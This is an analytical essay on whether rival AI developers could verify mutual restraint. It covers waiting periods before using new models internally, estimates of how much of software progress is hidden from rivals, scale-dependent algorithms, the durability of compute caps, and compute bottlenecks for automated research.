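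Anthropic's prospectus for investors gave rivals a plainer warning than any of these laws. Before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company defines this as progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Chinese officials could read the statement too, but it was one cautious sentence from one company, with no data.

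### Waiting before using a new model

Some proposals would slow the cycle at the point where staff switch to the new model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes such a delay among five principles for legislation, although Amodei still opposes a general pause. A company that developed a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a government agency could lengthen the period. Anthropic also said it would voluntarily try a 14-day version for each model that advances the frontier.

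The wait would slow research without stopping it, because staff could keep using the previous model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day version, these delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement adds little evidence that they are right.

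Critics think these delays are too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that once AI begins to improve itself in earnest, six more generations of Anthropic's models might lead to a decisive level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. But a wait does more than some measures that look more drastic. In Lifland's model, delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

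Anthropic's 14-day promise resembles an opening move in Osgood's scheme. It is small, Anthropic announced it in advance, and it does not depend on a rival's response. But it fails his requirement that a rival should be able to verify it. To do so, the rival would have to know when training ended, whether the new model counted as an advance, and which model the staff used for their research during the next two weeks. As with a promise to stop a research project, the company would look the same from outside whether or not it complied.

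Release dates would not help a rival much. The time between training and release already varies by months, as GPT-4 and Fable 5 showed, so nobody could detect an extra 14 days, or even 60. A company could also break the 14-day promise in full, and the breach would be over more than three months before a review as slow as METR's appeared.

An auditor inside the company could learn more. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that the company file a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with the waiting period starting on the filing date. The fingerprint shows that the model existed by that date and has not been swapped for another since, but it cannot show that staff did not use the model during the waiting period. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues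 that auditors would also need verified records of what the company's chips were doing to establish this, because the company could otherwise run the forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access similar to employees'. These evaluators might satisfy American competitors, especially if the same ones worked in every company, but they probably wouldn't satisfy China. Their public reports could also have the same kinds of redactions as METR's reports.

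Amodei's proposal covers a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every improvement, however small.

Other rules would give outsiders more evidence. In August Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Brinton would let them use only publicly available models, so a rival could test for itself the strongest model a compliant company was using. The rival would still need an insider to confirm that the company was not using a better one.

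## How much of AI progress is hidden?

The more AI progress comes from hidden inputs such as algorithms and data, the more those inputs damage reciprocal restraint. Nobody can measure their share directly, but researchers estimate how quickly software improves, and comparing that rate with the growth of compute gives a first approximation.

### Software's share of growth

*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better software. If a better method halves the compute needed to train a model, a developer's effective compute doubles.

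Suppose training compute grows by a factor of k each year and software efficiency by a factor of s. Effective compute then grows by a factor of s × k. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each part can have a share of the total:

software's share = log(s) / (log(s) + log(k))

If software and compute each grow fourfold a year, each accounts for half of the growth. If software grows 16-fold and compute fourfold, software accounts for two-thirds, because 16-fold growth is two fourfold increases and compute adds a third.

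An older figure for k, covering notable AI models of all kinds, is 4.1. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 5 for frontier language models since 2020. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 a year. Leading developers have outpaced this supply by using a growing share of the world's chips. Their share can still grow, since OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Eventually, though, k could fall toward 2.5.

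| Yearly growth of software efficiency (s) | Software's share if k = 4.1 | Software's share if k = 5 | Software's share if k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 30% | 43% |
| 3 | 44% | 41% | 55% |
| 10 | 62% | 59% | 72% |
| 50 | 73% | 71% | 81% |

Replacing the old figure for compute growth with the new one lowers software's share by only two or three points. The value of s matters far more, and researchers disagree widely about it.

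### How researchers estimate the speed of software

The best-known historical estimate of software progress is about a factor of 3 a year. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho et al. (2024) compared how well 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They fitted an equation relating a model's accuracy to its size, amount of training data and date. The equation treats a later date as equivalent to a larger model and more data, and the size of that effect gives the rate of software progress. They found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months. They also concluded that growing compute had contributed more than better algorithms, which fits the shares of 41 to 44 percent in the table.

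Predicting text well is only loosely related to doing useful work, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability with test scores. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. To estimate how much extra compute raises capability when the software stays the same, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each family with one recipe in several sizes. They attributed the rest of the improvement in the leading models to software. Their central estimate is that a year of software progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by 6.

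That estimate depends heavily on twelve Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. The uncertainty range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues did not know why Llama 3.1 was so different.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. For each level of capability, the author tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a 16-fold drop per year, and an average using the author's own weights was about 60-fold. Each trend line includes few models, and one level gave an implausible 30,000-fold drop per year. The author's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

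MIRI's figure measures how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after somebody has reached it. Followers have advantages that the leader lacks, such as distillation, so using 16 or 60 in the formula would probably overstate software's share at the frontier. The figure is more relevant to secret projects. If the compute needed falls 16-fold each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 6,000 next year. Barnett warns that dangerous models could eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors.

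In February 2026 Anson Ho, who had worked on both of the earlier studies, reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* for Epoch AI. The error bars on the main estimates ranged from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess was 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though he said this guess might change from day to day. One comparison he used as a check gives a lower figure, between 2 and 5 times a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

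Other summaries are more cautious than Ho. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that software improves 2 to 6 times a year and compute grows 5 times a year, which would make software's share 30 to 53 percent. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses another group's estimate that software accounts for 46 percent of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, but allows for anything from 31 to 71 percent.

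### What the statistics can get wrong

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares these estimates to economists' measurements of productivity. Economists count the labor and machinery that go into production, and attribute any growth these don't explain to productivity. Similarly, AI researchers estimate how much progress comes from compute and attribute the rest to software. If they misjudge how much compute helps, their estimate for software will be wrong too.

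*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) describes how this could happen. The equation in the 2024 study assumes all developers have equally good software at any given date, but some are ahead. Developers also choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. Suppose a developer with excellent methods can beat its competitors with a modest amount of data, while a weaker one needs a huge amount to keep up. The models trained on the most data will then look disappointing. As a result, the equation will underestimate how much data helps and attribute too much of the improvement to the passing of time, which it counts as software progress.

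The 2024 study may have overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine. The rate is inversely proportional to a number in the equation for how strongly more data improves a model. The study estimated this number at 0.04, while controlled experiments put it at about 0.37. The factor of nine applies to the logarithm of growth, so correcting for it would reduce growth from 3 times a year to 1.13 times, and software's share from 41 percent to 7 percent.

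Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the two sets of results could differ for many other reasons. The bias can also go the other way if the developers with the most data also have the best methods. In simulations with a true growth rate of 45 percent a year, the estimated rate was 93 percent when better methods were paired with less data and 16.5 percent when they were paired with more. Ho called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. It applies less to his later study with Denain, because models within one Llama family share the same software.

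As a remedy, Whitfill suggested running experiments, in which the researcher decides which software goes with how much compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in September 2026, describes one such experiment. The experimenters took a public recipe for building a model and a public collection of text from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models from scratch using combinations of the two. They reported that moving from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 per year.

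This makes the extreme version of Whitfill's correction look too pessimistic, since 1.57 is well above 1.13. The comparison is rough because the experiment used multiple-choice tests and the 2024 study used text prediction. The experiment probably understates progress at the frontier, because some improvements help only in models much larger than those it tested. Its largest models took 10^19 operations to train, one ten-millionth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

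### The missing second stage

Developers train a model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of general text. In *post-training*, it learns from worked examples and from tasks that reward good answers. Reasoning models get most of their special ability from post-training, but most estimates of software progress mainly describe pretraining.

To measure how efficiently developers use compute in post-training, researchers need to know how much they use, and few developers publish this. Anthropic has put progress in post-training at 3 times a year, but it called the figure informal and gave no reasoning. A 2025 Epoch AI analysis found that the first reasoning models gained roughly as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute.

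The best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. Better methods may explain much of the difference, but developers also used more compute for post-training and let models think for longer before answering, and Epoch AI's figures do not separate these causes. Ho's best guess of 10 is meant to account for post-training, which is a reason to prefer it to the older figure of 3, although its basis is weaker.

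### Data or algorithms?

If software improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which OpenAI had released almost six years earlier. Ho found that hard to believe, because the two models' designs are not very different. He suggested two explanations. One is that some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning they save more compute in larger models, so the growth of compute may explain part of the gain. The other is better data.

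Beren Millidge argues for the second explanation in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, and Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast numbers of artificial exercises in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Millidge relied on experience in the field, not detailed measurements. To settle the question, Millidge proposed training old and new designs on both old and new data.

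The 2026 experiment did much the same on a small scale. In models trained with 10^19 operations, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Both together cut it by a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 expected from multiplying the two. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* also cautions against dismissing the recipes, because large models may benefit less from carefully chosen data, and many design advances matter for keeping very large training runs from breaking down.

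Steven Byrnes, who is skeptical of the higher estimates, gives a rough breakdown of one fall in training costs in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). A small open-source model called nanochat matches GPT-2 but costs about 600 times less to train. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, faster code for 2.5 and better data for 8. Excluding hardware, these multiply to a factor of 100 over seven years, or slightly less than a factor of 2 per year.

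Byrnes also thinks that companies may count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, but the chips spend more time waiting for each other until engineers rewrite the code to keep them busy. The company might record the chips as growth in compute and the new code as software progress, although the engineers only restored the earlier efficiency.

### Software that rivals can see

Secret algorithms may therefore account for only a minority of software progress. Data is not necessarily easier for a rival to observe than algorithms, but developers buy some of it from outside suppliers. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of around $1 billion in 2025. They pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and example answers. Suppliers also build practice environments, such as copies of shopping websites, in which a model learns by trial and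 error. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Scale AI reported in February 2026 that nearly half of its new model-training projects involved such environments.

A rival could follow the suppliers' sales and job advertisements, or talk to some of the many people who do the work. It might learn that a developer was spending heavily on programming exercises, for example, but it would not know how good the exercises were or how much they had improved the developer's models. Developers also produce artificial data with their own models on their own chips, so for that data there is no outside supplier to watch.

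Some algorithms are public as well. DeepSeek has published MLA, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a method for training models with rewards. Epoch AI treats both as real innovations. A rival can read about such methods and assume that other developers will use them if they work.

The small-scale experiment gives a rough idea of how much software progress is public, because its recipes and data were open to anyone. Public software improved 1.57-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of total software progress if the total is tenfold a year, and about two-fifths if it is threefold. The public share could be larger, since the experiment left out other sources of data and could not capture improvements that need large models. But some methods become public too late for a rival to respond.

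### Visible chips, unseen work

The formula treats all training compute as visible, but a rival that counts a developer's chips cannot tell how many are training the next model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found that final runs took 12 percent of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

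In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers and half for research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If final training runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used only 5 percent of the company's compute. OpenAI could then have made these runs five times larger, a normal year's growth, by raising their share to 25 percent. That would have left fewer chips for experiments or customers, but a rival counting OpenAI's chips would have seen no change.

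These percentages refer to spending. Final training runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of actual operations is probably higher, leaving less room to expand them. A company also cannot keep shifting chips to final runs for long. Going from 5 percent to 100 percent would multiply training compute by 20, which is less than two years of growth at the current rate. A promise to stop adding chips would therefore limit training runs eventually, but a company could keep that promise and still enlarge its runs for a year or more.

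Over several years this makes less difference. OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold during 2024 and 2025, or 4.1-fold a year, while training compute at the frontier has grown 5-fold a year. The two figures cover different companies and periods, but the gap suggests that longer training runs and changes in how developers use their chips may increase training compute by a further factor of about 1.2 a year, which would not show up in a chip count.

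### A range for the hidden share

Two corrections turn software's share into an estimate of the hidden share. One removes the 1.57 times a year that public software provides, and the other adds the factor of 1.2 from unseen uses of compute. With compute growing 5 times a year, the result is

hidden share = log(1.2 × s / 1.57) / log(5 × s)

| Yearly growth of software efficiency (s) | Software's share | Hidden share |
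|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 18% |
| 3 | 41% | 31% |
| 10 | 59% | 52% |
| 50 | 71% | 66% |

Ho's best guess therefore puts the hidden share at about half, and his 80 percent interval puts it between roughly 20 and 65 percent. A lower figure is easier to defend if one trusts only controlled experiments and direct comparisons between models, which mostly give software growth of 1.5 to 5 times a year. A higher figure is reasonable if one thinks post-training has improved much faster than pretraining.

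The hidden share depends most on the speed of software progress, changing by nearly 50 points between s = 2 and s = 50. The next most important assumption is how much software rivals can see in time to use it. With s at 10, the hidden share would be 64 percent if published methods always came too late to be useful, and 35 percent if public software improved by a factor of 3 a year instead of 1.57. If growth in training compute slowed to match chip sales, which are growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, the hidden share would rise from 52 percent to about 63 percent.

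Most of the data behind these estimates also predates the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic in 2026, which probably raised software's share there. A more basic limitation is that the formula describes years in which compute and software grew together. If s is 10, a developer that froze its training compute would still increase its effective compute tenfold a year, instead of fiftyfold, but only if its software kept improving at the same pace without the extra chips.

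## Would slowing the visible inputs slow the hidden ones too?

Better software depends on chips in two ways. Researchers need computing power to find and test new methods, and some methods save far more computing power in a large training run than in a small one. If either dependence is strong, rivals that stopped adding chips would also slow the progress that outsiders cannot see, and they might only need to count each other's chips. So far researchers have needed surprisingly few chips to find new methods, but many to get the full benefit from them.

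### Finding a method takes few chips

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much computing power researchers had used to develop the methods behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that these models or their direct predecessors used. For each one, he added up the operations needed to train every model described in the paper that introduced it, and noted how powerful the hardware was. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100.

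Limiting hardware to eight H100s, or total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Engineers only had to run them briefly, though sometimes on a lot of hardware. The test of ZeRO, which spreads one model's training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

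Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, calls clusters of about eight H100s "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find all of them.

Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of training, the number of operations required grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 percent interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computing power per dollar improved by only about 1.3 times a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the growth. If the trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations. But a cluster of that size would draw only about 1.2 megawatts, a fifth as much as the sites that Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide. Researchers may also be using more compute partly because they have more, and not because good ideas have become harder to test.

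Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported. If they ran nine failed experiments for each one in a paper, they used ten times as much compute as he counted. The count also leaves out many later full-scale tests, all post-training methods, and the secret methods of closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which use the most compute. It may also overstate how much compute the research needs, because researchers who were short of chips would run smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner.

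Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His evidence supports this for the number of new ideas, but counting ideas gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer, so it cannot show how much progress would continue under a limit.

### Using it can take many

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how much individual methods matter. They started from Ho et al.'s estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to reproduce that gain in experiments. They took a small Transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more or less compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design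 to the Transformer, improved efficiency only 7.9 times, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times.

They then tested whether some methods help more in larger models. They trained modern Transformers, Transformers with older components, and LSTMs in sizes from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The two kinds of Transformer improved with compute at nearly the same rate, but the LSTMs improved more slowly. The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM therefore grew from 7.9 times at a low level of accuracy to 29 times at a higher one. The fitted curves imply that each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

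The switch to the Transformer was therefore a scale-dependent improvement. Gundlach and colleagues identify one other large example, a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training data. Kaplan scaling, an influential formula from 2020, favored bigger models. In 2022 researchers showed that model size and data should grow at the same rate, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The two formulas give similar results in moderately sized training runs, but Kaplan scaling becomes increasingly wasteful in very large ones.

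Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a large training budget in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, the new division of compute 3.7, and everything else about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the share of the first two is

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) = 88 percent

Two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. If this is right, much of what the historical estimates count as software progress came from using a few known methods with more and more chips.

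The calculation relies on a long extrapolation. The experiments went up to roughly 10^17 operations, about 100,000 times less than the 2023 budget, so small errors in the slopes of the curves become large errors in the total gain. Changing the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's slopes by 25 percent in either direction gives a total gain anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even if the curve still passes through a measured point. The two changes account for most of the gain throughout that range, so the conclusion that they dominate is more reliable than the total. That conclusion could still be wrong if Gundlach and colleagues tuned their LSTMs badly, which is possible because few researchers have studied how to scale them. The figure for dividing compute also assumes that developers had followed the older formula, and for many models nobody knows whether they did.

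Data is a more serious gap, because Gundlach and colleagues did not test it and left it out of their total. In the small models described in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, better text saved more compute than better recipes, so a developer with few chips could have had those gains too. Some data improvements may even help small projects most. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites a paper which found that filtering out poor text helps when compute is scarce but hurts when it is plentiful.

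Nobody has measured scale dependence in post-training as carefully. Forethought thinks it is probably strong, because a model can learn from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds, and small models seem to stop improving early. Strong scale dependence would matter a great deal for recent progress, most of which came after the period Gundlach and colleagues studied.

### How both findings can be true

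The Transformer is on Barnett's list of innovations that took very little compute to develop, and it is also the main source of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found only at large scale. Its inventors tested it with less computing power than one modern chip provides. Six years later, developers would have needed hundreds of times as much compute without it.

Other methods have followed the same pattern. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, seemed to offer little when researchers tested it on small models in 2019, but became important when models grew large enough to run short of memory. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, looked for this pattern by training a small language model at two sizes. Three methods expected to work at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5. Methods expected to need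 scale made the smaller model worse, but left the larger one about as good as the baseline. Neither model was big enough to show the benefits expected at the frontier.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes the same work and estimates that methods that need a lot of compute have supplied perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. The estimate is a rough judgment based mostly on a review of other papers. Josephson agrees with Gundlach and colleagues about which methods matter, but both analyses rely heavily on the history of the Transformer.

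A company might use eight chips to secretly discover something as good as the Transformer, but it would gain little until it trained a large model, which takes chips that a rival can count. Scher similarly argues that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to push the frontier have to run larger experiments, which are easier to detect.

This offers less protection against the leading developers, which already have enormous clusters. If they promised not to add chips, they could still use every new method that works at their present scale. They would lose only the extra benefit of more chips.

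Forethought estimated how much slower software progress would have been without growing compute. It used an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, in which the total gain in efficiency was 21,400-fold. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with growing compute, but would have doubled about every 13 months for a developer stuck at 10^18 operations. Even that slower pace came almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer, which can happen only once. In the revised paper, efficiency doubled about every 11 months with growing compute, while the gains available to a developer stuck at 10^16 operations imply a doubling about every 30 months.

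Moving from 7 months to 13 roughly halves software progress on a logarithmic scale. If the same correction applied to Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, a developer with frozen training compute would improve its software, and so its effective compute, about 3.5-fold a year (10^(7/13)). Its effective compute previously grew fiftyfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, it would keep about a third of that growth, compared with 59 percent if software progress did not depend on compute. This is only a rough guide, because the correction comes from training runs far smaller than today's. Progress could be faster, because methods that fail at 10^18 operations may work at 10^26, or slower, if nobody finds another advance as large as the Transformer.

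Forethought concludes that if most important methods are scale-dependent, a firm limit on compute works better than earlier estimates implied, and there is less need to restrict research. It also concludes that algorithmic progress is hard to slow while compute keeps growing. In a world that had never discovered the Transformer, a clumsy version built with 2026 hardware might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and researchers could hardly miss it. This is a problem for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan, which would let training runs grow from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.

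Forethought's argument is a reason for rivals exchanging small steps to make promises about chips rather than research. But the benefit may be temporary. A method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 today might cut it by a factor of 100 in a much larger run later. If researchers kept collecting such methods during a freeze, progress could jump when the freeze ended.

### How long would a cap last?

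Some proposals limit the size of training runs instead of the number of chips. MIRI's draft agreement, for example, would ban runs above 10^24 operations, about a hundredth the size of the largest runs today. Better software gradually makes such a cap less effective, because developers can do more with each permitted operation.

Suppose a dangerous system would need 1,000 times as much compute today as a cap allows. If software improves by a factor of s each year, a developer could build the system without breaking the cap after

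years = log(1,000) / log(s)

| Yearly growth of software efficiency (s) | Years until the cap fails |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 50 | 1.8 |

Even a cap ten times lower would last only 3.3 years longer if software improved twofold a year, and one year longer if it improved tenfold a year.

Scale dependence would make caps last longer, because developers under a cap could not get the full benefit of methods that need big runs. The cap in the example would last almost 11 years if efficiency doubled every 13 months, just under 6 years if it doubled every 7 months, and two and a half years at MIRI's median rate of 16-fold a year. Developers could also get around a cap by using more compute each time they run a finished model. The most basic difficulty is that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. The margin might be a factor of 10 instead of 1,000, and efficiency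 growing tenfold a year would use that up in one year.

MIRI's agreement therefore combines the cap with restrictions on research. Scher, who works there, argues that neither would be enough alone. Forethought's case for relying more on the cap is reasonable if software improves about twofold a year, since governments could do a lot in ten years. At tenfold a year, they would have to start replacing the cap almost as soon as they agreed on it.

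### Would automated researchers run short of chips?

AI systems that do research could shorten these periods. One of the main disputes about automated AI research is how much such systems could do with a fixed number of chips.

Automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats both as possible bottlenecks. Better software eases a shortage of chips to run on. If a new method lets a model run on half as many chips, a company can run twice as many copies on the chips it already has. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI reached expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's existing compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey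 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

It is less clear whether so many researchers could make do with the same number of experiments. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labor and compute start equally important, and a company then gets a hundred times as much labor but no more compute. If the elasticity is 0, every experiment needs a fixed amount of both, and the extra labor achieves nothing. If it is 1, total research effort rises tenfold, and if it is 2.58, about 35-fold.

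In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by using far more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. This approach gave an estimate of 2.58.

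Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. They assumed that what matters is the number of experiments close in size to the leading models, and these experiments became more expensive as the models grew. With this change, the elasticity fell to about 0. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

The data also include only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. If the true ratio was constant, even if it wasn't a third, their elasticity estimate would not change. If the ratio shifted over the years, both results could be wrong.

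Their second model implies that limiting only the size of training runs might speed up the search for better algorithms. If companies agreed to stop enlarging their training runs but kept buying chips, they could run more full-scale experiments every year. A limit on all chips would not have this effect.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models what would happen if compute for experiments were the only input that mattered. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, the paper projects that AI would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. If this model were right, rivals could slow hidden progress just by buying chips more slowly.

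But the model assumes that AI labor doesn't accelerate progress, which is what needs to be proved. Later evidence counts somewhat against it. When Whitfill and his co-authors wrote, the length of tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 7 months, but METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is about half that. If the model were right, the growth of compute would have sped up just as much, but Epoch AI still estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks have changed.

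People in the industry have tended to expect compute to be a bottleneck. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers from leading companies imagined that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, had replaced each employee. They thought that compute for experiments would probably limit progress even with this 900-fold increase in labor.

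Tom Davidson disagrees in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* He thinks that labor can replace compute more easily in AI research than in most other industries, and that there is a good chance a compute shortage would not slow automated research until a late stage. According to Josephson, Davidson also argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress continued even as fewer organizations could afford experiments at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at the leading companies now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than almost anyone had a few years ago.

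*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical company with as much compute as today's leading AI companies but fewer researchers and less time. It argues that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more. The argument shows that labor matters today, but today's companies could already be close to the point where more labor stops helping, since they chose how many people to hire based on the chips they had.

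A middle position is that labor and compute matter equally, as Cotra assumed in her estimate of Anthropic's speed-up. In Gan's model, too, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. In that case, a company that froze its chips while its AI labor quadrupled would still progress twice as fast as before. If its research compute had quadrupled too, its pace would have quadrupled. The freeze would therefore halve the company's potential pace, but a rival would still see it accelerating.

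Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and want companies to report how they divide spending among human staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. Until companies report this, a rival that has counted every chip will not know how much research those chips can support.

### DeepSeek and the chip controls

Limits on chips may also change what researchers work on. States that accepted limits on one kind of weapon have often put more effort into another, and AI developers might respond to a shortage of chips by looking harder for efficient algorithms. Barnett thinks strong limits could steer research toward methods that take less compute to develop and that work well in smaller models. These methods would be the hardest for a rival to detect and would weaken a cap the fastest.

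American export controls offer a partial test. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a weaker chip than the H100. Meta used 30.8 million hours on H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. DeepSeek saved compute with a more memory-efficient design, less precise arithmetic, and a *mixture of experts*, in which only part of the model processes each word. Sanderson and colleagues take this as evidence that hardware controls cannot stop progress in the countries they target.

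The case is weaker than the elevenfold difference suggests. The figures cover only final training runs, not the experiments before them, and Meta had less reason to economize. Mixtures of experts also existed long before the export controls, so DeepSeek might have used one anyway. Barnett lists 17 innovations in V3 and credits DeepSeek with developing 5 of them, although he notes that developers tend to cite their own work.

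DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Josephson says the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale, and therefore expects export controls to slow the discovery of major new methods without stopping smaller gains. Barnett is more doubtful that the controls slow algorithmic progress, because rival states already have enough chips for the experiments on his list.

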